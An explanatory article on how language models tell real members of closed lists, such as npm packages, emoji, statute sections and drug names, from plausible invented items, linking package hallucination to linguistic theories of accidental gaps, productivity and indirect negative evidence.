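# How language models separate members of a closed list from plausible items that never existed

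## What is a closed inventory, and what is a plausible item outside it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, write by continuing patterns from a vast body of earlier text, and sometimes the result names a thing that does not exist. For example, programmers load parts of Ember, a framework for building web applications, under names such as `@ember/service`. Many JavaScript packages (bundles of reusable code that a programmer downloads by name) have names of the same form, so a model may tell a programmer to run `npm install @ember/service`. The command fails because Ember ships that part only inside its main package. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same 40,000 or so programming questions to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five models' answers included the same four non-existent packages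 in Ember's namespace.

npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers install packages, is a *closed inventory*: a finite collection whose membership an authority, registry or standard fixes at a given date. An item on the list is a *member*. A *plausible non-member* follows the patterns of the members but is not on the list, and `@ember/service` is one. An *ill-formed item* breaks the patterns themselves, as a package name with a space in it does. Models do produce ill-formed names (Churilov set aside 231 distinct ones that no registry would accept), but a simple format check catches them. No format check catches a plausible non-member. Linguists draw a similar line among the words a language lacks, where a permitted but unused form is an *accidental gap*.

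| Inventory | Member | Plausible non-member | Ill-formed item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | flag of England | flag of California | a flag code without its closing mark |
| US federal statutes | Title 18, section 1030 (computer fraud) | Title 18, section 1052 | Title 18, section "blue" |
| Drug names | ketanserin | doltanserin (an invention) | xqrtv |
| Software packages | `@ember/test-helpers` | `@ember/service` | `ember test helpers` |

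### Who keeps the lists

The Unicode Consortium, a non-profit standards body, decides which emoji exist. Anyone may propose one, and a working group reviews the proposals and forwards a very small share. The Consortium's specification, *Unicode Emoji* (2025), says there is no simple answer to how many emoji there are. Many emoji are sequences of characters that a phone draws as a single picture. The flag of a region, for instance, consists of a black flag, some invisible letters that spell the region's code, and a closing mark. A sequence without the closing mark is ill-formed, and one whose code belongs to no region is well-formed but invalid. California has a valid code, but its flag is not on the Consortium's list of emoji "recommended for general interchange", which does include the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. People who ask whether an emoji exists nearly always mean whether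 it is on this list, because phone makers build their keyboards from it.

The emoji reference site Emojipedia counted 3,790 recommended emoji in *What's New In Unicode 16.0* and 3,953 a year later, in *What's New In Unicode 17.0* (2025). In *What's New On World Emoji Day 2026* (2026), it expected version 18 to bring the total to 3,972. The Unicode Consortium's blog (2026) announced that version on 16 September 2026. Encoded emoji are never removed, so the list almost only grows. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Guidelines for Submitting Unicode Emoji Proposals*, completing a set counts in a proposal's favour, and version 8 added five emoji, including the scorpion, to complete the zodiac. But resemblance to an existing emoji does not justify a new one. The guidelines give the example of a vacuum cleaner, which would add nothing new because there is already a broom. Extending the list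 by analogy can therefore produce plausible emoji that don't exist as well as real ones.

In the United States, Congress passes the laws, and the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, part of the House of Representatives, arranges the general and permanent ones into the United States Code. The office's *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and Features* counted 52 broad titles in 2014. Congress had enacted 26 of them as law in their own right, and the editors had compiled the others from many separate acts. The titles contain tens of thousands of numbered sections, but some numbers are unused. In Title 18, the criminal code, no section has a number in the 1050s, which fall between a chapter on fraud and a chapter on fugitives, so a citation to section 1052 looks ordinary but refers to a section that doesn't exist. The office's *Positive Law Codification* explains that when Congress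 enacts a title as law, it repeals the old text and restates it with the same meaning, often under a new number. A citation can therefore go out of date while the law it refers to stays in force.

For drugs, the World Health Organization (WHO) selects one international nonproprietary name for each substance, which appears in textbooks and package leaflets beside any brand name. The Finnish Medicines Agency (Fimea) puts the total at about 12,100 substances in its undated page *International Nonproprietary Names for Pharmaceutical Substances (INN)*. Related drugs share a *stem*, which lets doctors and pharmacists recognise a drug's group from its name, according to WHO's *Health products policy and standards*. The ending *-anserin*, in the list of stems *International Nonproprietary Names (INNs)*, marks drugs that block serotonin receptors. Ketanserin is a real drug with this ending, but anyone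 can easily make up another such name, and a pharmacist could still infer a drug group from it.

WHO selects new drug names in batches. Its *INN 82nd Executive Summary* (2026) reports 292 requests at one consultation, from which the experts selected 275 new names; two requests failed the criteria, applicants withdrew five, and ten had to wait. A selected name is at first only proposed. Anyone had four months to object after WHO's *Proposed International Nonproprietary Names* (2026) appeared on 20 July. Names reach the recommended lists, such as WHO's *INN Recommended List 95* (2026), only later.

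Anyone with an email address can add a name to the package registries PyPI (for Python) and npm, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. In July 2026, PyPI held about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. New names appear every hour, and some disappear, for instance when a registry removes malware. A name can also become a member because a model invented it. An attacker who learns which names models tend to make up can register one and wait for programmers to install it. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 had been registered about six months later. Defenders may have registered some of these to reserve them.

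### How a model arrives at a name

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a *next-token probability* for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole name is the product of the steps:

P(name | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | context, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

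Suppose a model in the middle of an Ember project has just written `npm install`, and it gives `@ember` a probability of 0.3, then `/` 0.9, then `service` 0.2 (these figures are invented). The probability of the full name is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.054, or about one answer in nineteen. Real text supports each step, since real packages begin with `@ember/` and `service` often follows `@ember/` in correct code, but no step checks whether the full name is in the registry.

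The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In *pretraining*, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large collection of text. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on example conversations and on scores for its answers. Most of its behavior as an assistant comes from this stage, including when it declines to answer. Between reading a token and predicting the next, the model computes long lists of numbers called *internal activations*. Researchers can record these and test whether they differ between members and non-members, regardless of what the model then writes.

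*Hallucination* usually means fluent output that is false or refers to nothing. With closed inventories, it mostly means presenting a non-member as a member. The alternative is *abstention*, which means declining to answer or stating that the item is unknown or does not exist.

### What is not listed

A registry follows what database theorists call the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything the list does not contain is false. If PyPI has no entry for a name, there is no such package, whatever other evidence suggests. Ordinary prose does not follow this rule. A cookbook without a recipe for lentils does not imply that lentils do not exist. The United States Code also uses a closed-world rule. Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Tables I, II, IV, V and VI of the United States Code* show where the provisions of old titles went when Congress revised them. They include a note that a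 missing provision should be taken as a sign of repeal or omission, because readers could not normally infer that much from its absence.

The rule works only with the right list and the right date. `@ember/service` is in Ember's catalogue of modules but not in npm. Churilov's earlier count missed this difference and listed 26 correct import statements among the inventions common to all five models. In those statements, the module has a different name from the package that contains it. The date matters because lists change. The chess pawn, for example, was not an emoji in version 5 of the emoji data but was one in version 11. Churilov therefore judges each package name as of when the model wrote it, so a name registered a week later still counts as an error.

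Language models train mostly on ordinary prose, which seldom mentions what a list lacks because there is too much to mention. Eight lower-case letters can form about 209 billion strings. Even if every package name on PyPI were one of them, only one string in 244,000 would be a real name. Few of the strings are plausible package names, but there are still far more plausible ones than anybody would write down. People record an absence when somebody has a reason to care about it. For example, the Unicode Consortium publishes a list of emoji requests that shows which ones it has turned down.

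Text can also be wrong about what the list contains. In July 2025 the technology site MacRumors published *iOS 26 Emoji Will Include Bigfoot, Apple Core, Distorted Face, Fight Cloud* (2025). The apple core was then on the draft list for version 17. Unicode withdrew it so late that Emojipedia first reported it as part of the release and had to add a correction. A month later, *ESR Report for UTC #185 (2025Q4)* (Daniel, 2025) recorded the decision to drop it from version 18 as well, and the Unicode Consortium has since given its code number to the pickle. Training data taken from the web that summer could have included several confident announcements of an apple core emoji and perhaps one editor's note correcting them.

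### Two ways to be wrong

*False acceptance* means treating a non-member as a member. *False rejection* means treating a member as a non-member, or declining to answer about it. It is easy to get rid of either kind of error by committing the other. Imagine a test with 100 members and 100 plausible non-members, and three models:

| Model | False acceptances | False rejections | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
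| accepts everything | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 points |
| rejects everything | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 points |
| abstains on 80 non-members and 10 members | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 70 points |

The model that rejects everything never accepts a non-member, but it is useless. *Selectivity* is how much more often a model abstains on non-members than on members, here 80% minus 10%, or 70 percentage points. Both indiscriminate models score zero because they treat members and non-members alike.

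One of the five models Churilov tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. It had the highest rate of invented names per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per question asked (2.15%), because an empty answer contains no packages. Neither figure shows whether it declined on the questions where it would otherwise have erred. Showing this would require a test with both members and non-members of the list, and a fair number of studies include only one.

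Selectivity does not depend on how common non-members are, but the mix of errors that users see does. If the third model in the table receives 1,000 queries, of which only 50 concern non-members, it will wrongly accept 10 of those 50 and wrongly reject 95 of the 950 queries about members. Its users would complain mainly about refusals, and a developer who listened to them might well make the model more willing to answer, which would increase false acceptances.

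### Knowing, existing and producing

Whether an item exists depends on the list, not on whether a model knows it. In practice, a model counts as knowing an item if it can recall correct information about it. The difference between existing and being known is clearest for new and obscure members. The lighthouse became an emoji in September 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then cannot have learned this, unless the data included the proposal. The right answer is then "I don't know this item". Answering "this item does not exist" would be a false rejection, even though it sounds better informed. Most package names on npm are obscure enough to cause the same problem even if they predate the training cutoff.

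Inventories also differ in whether a model can write an item that isn't on the list. A model can write a non-existent package name, drug name or section number as easily as a real one. It can also write the code for a Californian flag emoji, although most phones will show a plain black flag or a sign that something is missing. But a single-character emoji needs a code number, and an emoji outside the list has none. Unicode has never encoded a seahorse emoji, so a model that tries to write one has to write something else.

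## How do linguists separate possible words from actual ones?

English has the word *brick* but neither *blick* nor *bnick*. Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle compared the three in 1965, as Hayes and Wilson recount in *A Maximum Entropy Model of Phonotactics and Phonotactic Learning* (2008). English speakers accept *blick* as a possible word and reject *bnick*. *Blick* is an accidental gap, and *bnick* is a *systematic gap* because the rules of English exclude it. Among software packages, `@ember/service` is like *blick*, and a name with a space in it is like *bnick*.

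Children learn this difference although they hear only existing words, which fit more than one rule. Chomsky and Halle gave two such rules. The narrower one allows only *r* between an initial *b* and *-ick*, which excludes *bnick* but also *blick*. The broader one requires any consonant between an initial stop (a sound such as *b* or *k*) and a vowel to be *l* or *r*, which excludes *bnick* but allows *blick*. Speakers evidently learn something like the broader rule. For a closed inventory, the narrower rule would wrongly accept fewer items.

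### Filters and blocking

Rules for building words from parts also allow words that don't exist. English forms nouns from verbs with endings such as *-al* and *-ation*. *Recite* has both *recital* and *recitation*, but *arrive* has only *arrival*, not *arrivation*. In *Prolegomena to a Theory of Word Formation* (1973), Halle proposed that a speaker's knowledge of words includes a list of meaningful parts, rules that combine them, and a filter. The rules produce both *arrival* and *arrivation*. The filter marks words like *arrivation* as unavailable for use in sentences. It also adds information specific to individual words, such as that a recital is usually a concert.

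Such a filter needs a mark for every missing word, and free combination can produce any number of those, whereas a registry needs no marks because of its closed-world rule. Halle also considered a version in which the products of productive rules exist by default, so that only unproductive rules need marks. *Productivity* is the degree to which speakers extend a pattern to new items. *The sufficiency principle hyperinflates the price of productivity* (Goldberg, 2018) gives *crumbliness* and *dingbattiness* as examples of the highly productive ending *-ness*. The *-th* of *warmth* is hardly productive.

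Mark Aronoff's *Word Formation in Generative Grammar* (1976) attributed many gaps in the vocabulary to words that already exist. In this account, a stored word *blocks* a new one with the same stem and meaning. *Glory* blocks *gloriosity*, but *curiosity* is possible because *curious* has no such noun. Aronoff exempted *-ness*, arguing that the ending is so regular that speakers need not store the words it forms, and *gloriousness* is indeed acceptable. But the exemption has limits, since *youngness* sounds odd beside *youth*. Goldberg attributes this to competition between ways of expressing the same meaning. A learner who always hears *youth* where *youngness* would fit can infer that *youngness* is unavailable. Psychologists call this inference *preemption* and have tested it in experiments.

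Some closed inventories have something like blocking, where an existing item keeps out another that would do the same job. The broom emoji weakens the case for adding a vacuum cleaner emoji, and the name *ketanserin* rules out a second nonproprietary name for the same drug. But npm accepts any number of packages that do the same job, and nothing in the neighbouring sections of the criminal code explains why section 1052 is missing.

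### Degrees of wordlikeness

Experiments do not find a clear boundary between the two kinds of gap that the examples so far suggest. Coleman and Pierrehumbert, in *Stochastic phonological grammars and acceptability*, analysed an experiment in which six people heard invented words and judged whether each could be English. Everyone heard each word twice, so a word could receive up to 12 votes against it. In each pair of words, one had a sound sequence that English lacks, such as *ml* at the beginning, where the other had one that English uses, such as *gl*.

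In 61 of the 75 pairs, listeners gave the worse rating to the word with the non-existent sequence. This pattern was much less reliable between words from different pairs. Listeners preferred *mrupation*, which begins with a sequence that no English word has, to *spletisak*, whose parts all occur in English. Like *spletisak*, *finkslup* violates no known constraint, yet all 12 votes went against it.

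To explain these ratings, Coleman and Pierrehumbert built a grammar from 48,580 dictionary words of one or two syllables. It assigns a probability to each syllable's opening consonants and to the rest of the syllable, then multiplies these to get the word's probability. The logarithm of this product predicted the votes better than the probability of the word's worst part did. In *mrupation*, for example, the familiar *-ation* partly makes up for the unusual *mr*. Many theories of sound structure had assumed that a single serious violation is enough to make a word unacceptable. A language model similarly multiplies probabilities to get the probability of a package name, so a common beginning and ending can make up for an unusual combination.

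Hayes and Wilson modelled graded judgements with weighted constraints. A form's score h is the sum of the weights of the constraints it violates, counted once for each violation, and its relative probability is e^(−h):

h(x) = w₁C₁(x) + w₂C₂(x) + … + wₙCₙ(x)

Here Cᵢ(x) is the number of times that form x violates constraint i, and wᵢ is that constraint's weight. In their simplest example, the constraint against word-initial vowels has weight 3 and the constraint against word-final consonants has weight 2. A consonant followed by a vowel violates neither, so its value is e⁰ = 1. Adding a final consonant lowers the value to e⁻² ≈ 0.14. A vowel on its own has the value e⁻³ ≈ 0.05, and a vowel followed by a consonant violates both constraints, so its value is e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007.

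Hayes and Wilson's program learned 23 constraints and their weights from a list of the consonant sequences that begin English words. It received no examples of impossible sequences. Its predictions correlated at 0.946 with the judgements of 33 schoolchildren in a 1966 experiment.

The program's scores also show why a cutoff fails to separate real beginnings from nonexistent ones. The impossible beginning *rt* scores 21.81, far worse than any real one. But *stw*, which begins no English word, scores 3.76, slightly better than the 3.91 for the *thw* of *thwart*, so no cutoff can accept *thw* and reject *stw*. Hayes and Wilson regard the poor scores of rare but real sequences as realistic, because speakers also tend to rate such sequences lower.

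Which gaps count as accidental also depends on the grammar a linguist assumes. Belz (2000), in *Multi-Syllable Phonotactic Modelling*, compared the syllables that occur in different positions in English words. Of the 6,177 distinct syllables that begin longer words, 43% occur in no other position. A grammar with a single class of syllable allows any syllable in any position, so it admits many words that are really systematic gaps.

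Plausibility is a matter of degree, but an item either belongs to a closed inventory or doesn't. Some English words begin with *thw* and none begin with *stw*, and a learner has to store that fact separately from the general pattern.

### Words that occur only once

The linguist Harald Baayen proposed a way to estimate productivity from a sample of text:

P = n₁ / N

N is the number of times words with a given ending occur in the sample. Linguists call each occurrence a *token* and each different word a *type*. This sense of "token" differs from the word pieces that a language model reads. A type that occurs exactly once is a *hapax*, and n₁ is the number of hapaxes with the ending.

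Suppose a sample contains 10,000 occurrences of *-ness* words, and 150 of these words occur only once (the numbers are invented). Then P is 150/10,000, or 0.015. If the sample also contains 10,000 occurrences of *-th* words, all repetitions of *truth*, *length*, *health* and a dozen others, then n₁ and P are both zero for *-th*. Speakers keep making new *-ness* words as they need them, and most of these are rare.

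The same fraction estimates the chance that the next *-ness* word will be one that has not occurred before. To see why, remove one of the 10,000 occurrences at random. The remaining 9,999 lack that word only if it was a hapax, so the chance of this is exactly 150 in 10,000. If the text continues in the same way, the next *-ness* word is in the same position as the one removed, and it will be new with a probability of about 1.5%. In general, if type i has probability pᵢ, dividing the expected number of hapaxes by N gives

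E[n₁] / N = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

Each term on the right is the chance that a token is of type i and that the N − 1 tokens before it are not. The sum is therefore the chance that the Nth token is new. Statisticians call n₁/N the *Good–Turing estimate*, after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing. Coleman and Pierrehumbert used Good's method to give a small probability to syllable parts that their dictionary lacked. The estimate also appears in a lower bound on how often language models hallucinate.

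On a closed list, P must eventually fall to zero. Once every member has occurred at least twice, there are no hapaxes left. How soon this happens depends on how common the members are. In many collections, including the words of a language, a few items are very common and most are rare. *Zipf's law* describes an idealised case in which the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The table shows the expected P for a hypothetical closed list of one million names:

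| Mentions in the sample | P if all names are equally common | P under Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 1 million | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 10 million | 0.00005 | 0.026 |
| 100 million | practically 0 | 0.000009 |

Ten million mentions give an average of ten per name. If the names are equally common, almost all of them have appeared. If their frequencies follow Zipf's law, about 237,000 have not, and one mention in 38 will still be of a new name. By this measure the list looks more productive than *-ness* in the invented example above, although nobody has added anything to it.

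Package names probably resemble the Zipfian list, since a few are used constantly and most are obscure. A learner who sees only text would rightly expect to meet more new names, but couldn't tell from P whether the list is closed or which unseen names are on it.

Yang (2023) also argues, in *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle*, that Baayen's measures miss patterns that are productive only within part of the vocabulary and do not match the course of children's learning. He prefers to count only types. Hayes and Wilson's results give this choice some support, because their model fitted the schoolchildren's judgements slightly better when it learned from type counts than from token counts.

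### The Tolerance Principle

Yang's alternative is a limit on exceptions. As stated by Yang in *A User’s Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, a rule that covers N items is productive if and only if the number of exceptions e is small enough:

e ≤ N / ln N

Under the Tolerance Principle, a learner extends a pattern that could apply to N items only if it has no more than N/ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. If there are more, the learner memorises the items that follow the pattern and does not extend it. A set of 10 items can have 4 exceptions, a set of 100 can have 21, and a set of 5,000 can have 587, which is less than 12%. Rules are easier to learn from a small vocabulary because smaller sets can have a larger share of exceptions.

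The formula comes from comparing two search times. Yang assumes that speakers go through the exceptions one by one, most common first, before applying a rule, and that word frequencies follow Zipf's law. Without a rule, the speaker must search a list of all N words, which takes N/H_N steps on average, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With a rule and e exceptions, finding an exception takes e/H_e steps on average, and every regular word has to wait until the speaker has checked all e exceptions. The average time is

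T(N, e) = (e/N) × (e/H_e) + (1 − e/N) × e

Searching a complete list of 100 words takes 19.3 steps. A rule with 10 exceptions takes only 9.3, but one with 40 exceptions takes 27.7, so the speaker does better without it. The two methods take equally long at a little over 20 exceptions. For N words, N/ln N approximates this number.

The English past tense fits the formula. In a collection of speech addressed to children, 127 of the 1,022 verbs that occur in the past tense are irregular. This is below the limit of 147 exceptions, so *-ed* is productive.

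Learners often have no evidence that an item is an exception to a rule but have never heard it follow the rule either. Yang's *Sufficiency Principle* covers these cases. If a learner has heard M of N items follow the rule, the rule is productive only if the remaining N − M items do not exceed N/ln N. Yang applied this to sentences such as "give her a book". Of the 40 most common English verbs with a suitable meaning, 30 occur in this pattern. Ten do not, and the limit is about 11, so the pattern is productive for a child who knows only these verbs. Children do overextend it, as in "I said them no". Of the 50 most common verbs, 16 do not occur in the pattern, and the limit is about 13. A learner with this larger vocabulary should abandon the rule and memorise the individual verbs, even if nobody has corrected a mistake.

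Experiments with small artificial languages support the limit. Kathryn Schuler and colleagues taught children nine invented nouns. When five nouns shared a plural ending and four were irregular, almost all the children used the ending for new nouns. When three were regular and six irregular, none did. Emond and Shi tested 14-month-old infants on a word-order rule with 16 sentences, for which the limit is 5.77 exceptions. The infants generalised the rule when there were five exceptions but not six.

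A pattern can also be productive when most words do not follow it. Hans-Olav Enger argued in 2022 that such minority patterns refute the principle. The German plural ending *-s*, for example, applies to about 3% of the nouns that children commonly hear, yet speakers readily use it for new words such as *iPhone*. Yang answers that learners divide the vocabulary when no rule works for all of it. Suppose that 20 of 50 nouns take one ending, 20 take another and 10 take a third. Each ending then has at least 30 exceptions, well over the limit of 12. But if learners can identify the nouns that take the first two endings by gender or sound, each of those endings can be productive within its own group. The third can then serve as the default for the remaining nouns.

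### Sea animals with and without an emoji

The principle can be applied to the rule "a sea animal has an emoji", using invented counts. Suppose someone can think of 20 sea animals and has seen emoji for 15 of them. The other five are fewer than the limit of 20/ln 20, or about 6.7, so the rule is productive. This person would expect the next sea animal they think of, perhaps the seahorse, to have an emoji too.

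A marine biologist might think of 40 sea animals and have seen emoji for 24. The other 16 exceed the limit of 10.8, so the biologist should just memorise the 24. In this case, someone who knows less about the sea is more likely to believe that a seahorse emoji exists. The biologist might still find a narrower rule that passes the test, such as one about shellfish.

The Sufficiency Principle applies to both people, since almost nobody mentions that an animal lacks an emoji. The principle predicts when a learner will generalise, not whether the generalisation is true. Even a productive rule has exceptions that the learner must memorise, and somebody who has no reason to memorise the seahorse as an exception will wrongly conclude that it has an emoji.

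### Objections to the principle

Goldberg argues that the Sufficiency Principle requires too much evidence. English speakers freely attach *pre-* to nouns and names, as in *pre-Watergate*. Under the principle, a speaker who knows 1,000 words that could take *pre-* would need to hear about 855 of them with the prefix before forming a new one. The speaker would also have to remember all 855 to keep count, although the purpose of a rule is to save effort.

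Yang replied that learning a word does not make a learner consider every possible use of it, so *truck* and *milk* do not count towards N for *pre-*. This makes N more reasonable but doesn't settle which words count. If only words already heard with *pre-* counted, none would be missing and the rule would automatically pass. The emoji example has the same weakness, because the answer depends on which animals come to mind.

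Other objections concern how the principle was derived. *Intolerant Data* tested the principle in its original form on hypothetical data and on records of eight children's language. The hypothetical data and the data from seven of the children contradicted its predictions.

Yang concedes that the formula works better than its assumptions justify. For nine words, the exact calculation allows three exceptions and the approximation allows four. The children in Schuler's experiment tolerated four. In one version of that experiment, the regular nouns were also the most common, so a complete list would have been faster to search than a rule with exceptions, but the children still used the rule. These results support the threshold as a description of what children do, but they are evidence against search time as the explanation.

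Linguists also disagree about whether productivity is all or nothing. Vsevolod Kapatsinski found graded productivity in adults who learned an artificial language. Yang answers that adults in such tasks tend to reproduce the frequencies they have heard, while children tend to settle on one rule.

Language models seem closer to the adults. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) adapted the infant experiments for BabyBERTa, a small language model designed to learn from roughly as much text as a child hears. They trained many copies from scratch on nonsense sentences, each made of three invented words followed by the same words in a different order. In regular sentences the first two words swapped places, and in exceptions the last two did. They then used new words to test whether a model assigned a higher probability to the regular order than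 to an order that had never occurred in training.

Accuracy declined gradually as the share of exceptions rose. None of six statistical tests found a significant drop at N/ln N, the Tolerance Principle's limit on exceptions, and many models did well with more exceptions than that. Repetition also affected learning, although under the principle it should not. Models learned nothing from four passes through 4,000 sentences, even without exceptions, but learned something from ten passes through 2,000.

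A model could pass the test by learning that both training orders were possible, without treating either as the rule, so high accuracy above the threshold is weaker evidence against the principle than it appears. The lack of any sudden change at the threshold is stronger evidence. There is little reason to expect models of this kind to stop extending a pattern at a fixed number of exceptions.

### Coining a word by using it

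All these theories describe language learners, and speakers of a language can fill an accidental gap by using the missing word. Goldberg gives the example of *pre-Trump*, which somebody might coin because the period has no other name. Listeners understand it the first time they hear it because they know words like *pre-Watergate*. It doesn't need to be in a dictionary to be usable, and if enough people repeat it, it becomes an ordinary English word.

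Nobody can create a statute or an emoji just by using its name. If a thousand lawyers cited section 1052 of Title 18, the section would still not exist, because only Congress can enact it. However often people write about a seahorse emoji, it won't appear on keyboards until the Unicode Consortium encodes it. Even on npm, which is open to anyone, a name becomes a member only when someone registers it.

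A generalisation that is correct in a language can therefore be wrong for a closed list. A writer who needs a noun for the quality of being a dingbat can form *dingbattiness* without checking whether anyone has used it before, but a programmer who forms a package name by analogy has to check the registry to see whether the package exists.

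## Do language models treat absence as evidence?

Most English speakers have probably never heard the verbs *last* or *defenestrate* in the passive, yet they reject *One hour was lasted by the meeting* and accept *The editor was defenestrated by the writer*. In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) use these verbs to illustrate the classic puzzle of how children tell impossible forms from ones they just haven't heard, when adults rarely correct their grammar.

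*Indirect negative evidence* is what a learner can infer from things people do not say. Linguists have proposed two forms of it. Under *entrenchment*, every use of a word in other patterns is evidence against the missing one. Under *preemption*, the only evidence is a competing expression used where the missing form would have fitted. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) gives the example of *Mom laughed the baby*, the kind of sentence that children sometimes produce. Both *the baby laughed* and *Mom made the baby laugh* are evidence against it under entrenchment, but only the second is evidence under preemption, because it expresses the same meaning.

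Closed lists could provide both kinds of evidence. Suppose a model's training data includes thousands of pages about Ember, none of which shows `@ember/service` being installed. Under entrenchment, all these pages are evidence that the package doesn't exist, but under preemption, the evidence comes only from pages where a programmer needs that part of Ember and installs the main package instead.

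### Why nobody says "the asleep cat"

English speakers say *the cat is asleep* and *the sleeping cat*, but not *the asleep cat*. *Afraid*, *awake* and *ashamed* are similarly odd before a noun. In 2011 Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg tested whether people extend this restriction to invented adjectives of the same form (a-adjectives). *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) reports that people put familiar a-adjectives before the noun 20% of the time, compared with 78% for other familiar adjectives. They did so 62% of the time for invented a-adjectives and 88% for other invented adjectives, so they applied the restriction, though more weakly, to words they had never heard. In a second experiment, hearing an invented a-adjective once or twice after the noun, as in *the cat that's asleep*, made people avoid it before the noun even more.

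Boyd and Goldberg attributed the restriction to preemption, in which people keep hearing *the cat that's asleep* where *the asleep cat* would have done. Yang objected in 2015 that positive evidence is enough. A-adjectives behave in other ways like prepositional phrases and words such as *ahead*, which also do not stand before a noun. For example, people say both *well aware* and *well ahead*. A learner who notices these similarities can put a-adjectives in the same class without drawing any conclusion from absence. On either account, speakers learn a restriction on a whole class of words.

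### Models and invented adjectives

Bonial and colleagues ran a similar test on seven language models. They paired a-adjectives with near-synonyms, such as *asleep* with *sleeping*, and placed each adjective before and after the noun. In a second set of sentences, they replaced the adjectives with invented words. For example, a model might choose between *the asneld cat* and *the cat that was asneld*. The invented word *blelming* served as the ordinary adjective for comparison.

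Five models made a forced choice: they picked the more natural of two sentences, which the researchers presented in both orders. For the other two, the researchers calculated *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a text, and counted the sentence with the lower surprisal as the model's choice. They scored GPT-4o-mini both by its choices and by the probabilities of its answers, with the same results. The table shows how often each adjective came before the noun:

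| | Familiar a-adjectives | Other familiar adjectives | Invented a-adjectives | Other invented adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Boyd and Goldberg) | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.5% | 85% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45% | 72.5% | 35% | 42.5% |
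| Qwen3-32B (surprisal) | 0% | 0% | 75% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base (surprisal) | 0% | 5% | 75% | 20% |

All five forced-choice models avoided putting familiar a-adjectives before the noun. The table shows almost no difference between a-adjectives and other adjectives for the surprisal models, because the longer sentence had the lower surprisal for nearly every adjective. But placing an adjective before the noun raised surprisal more for a-adjectives than for the others, by 2.81 nats in Qwen3-32B and 3.07 nats in Llama (a nat is a unit based on the natural logarithm), which shows that the restriction affected these models too.

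The models did not show the restriction with invented words. On average, the five forced-choice models put a-adjectives before the noun half a percentage point more often than other adjectives, whereas people put them there 26 points less often. The two surprisal models appeared to favor a-adjectives in that position, by 45 and 55 points. The surprisal figures are less reliable because the same method missed a restriction on familiar words that the models had learned.

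The models could tell invented a-adjectives from other invented adjectives. Bonial and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek to classify 20 of each as "restricted" or "ordinary". The models classed 95 to 100% of the a-adjectives as restricted and 90 to 100% of the others as ordinary. Yet in the forced-choice test, the same models put invented a-adjectives before the noun 70 to 80% of the time. Noticing the initial *a* might be enough to pass the classification test, particularly when the question mentions a restriction. Even so, a model that classifies an item correctly when asked may not use that classification when it chooses what to write.

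Invented words were not too difficult in themselves, at least for the stronger models. In another test, the context established that a *glempkit* was a container, and in the final sentence somebody sipped the glempkit, meaning its contents. The alternative sentence treated an invented substance as a container. People preferred the first kind of sentence 94% of the time, Qwen3-32B 85% and GPT-5.4 75%. The other models ranged from 49% to 65%.

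The last experiment tested verbs. English allows both *sold the document to her sister* and *sold her sister the document*, but *pushed me the box* sounds odd compared with *pushed the box to me*. Bonial and colleagues introduced each invented verb in four sentences that showed its meaning, which was something like selling for *blesp* and transporting for *brulm*. With familiar verbs, six of the seven models chose the *sold her sister* pattern more often for verbs of transfer than for verbs of motion, by 10 to 30 percentage points. With invented verbs, the difference fell from 30 to 22.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and from 22.5 to 12.5 for GPT-5.4. For the other models, it was between −5 and +5 points. DeepSeek scored exactly 50% in every condition, as it would have if it always chose the first option. The three models also tested on classification classified every invented verb correctly.

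Bonial and colleagues suggest that the restriction on verbs partly survived because verbs of motion share a meaning, while a-adjectives do not. They attribute the overall failure to training. Texts record only the combinations that people used, so predicting the next token does not directly train a model to compare these with the ones people avoided. But absence does have some effect on training, because probabilities add up to one. Whenever training makes the actual next token more likely, it makes others less likely. A model could therefore learn how a particular word is not used, if the word occurs often enough.

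### Exceptions that models do learn

The English passive is one case where language models learn from absence. Leong and Linzen found in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (2023) that the probabilities from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, closely matched people's judgements of which verbs work in the passive. They then trained their own models on 100 million words, roughly what an English speaker has heard by adolescence. Across 28 verbs, the models' judgements correlated with people's at 0.91.

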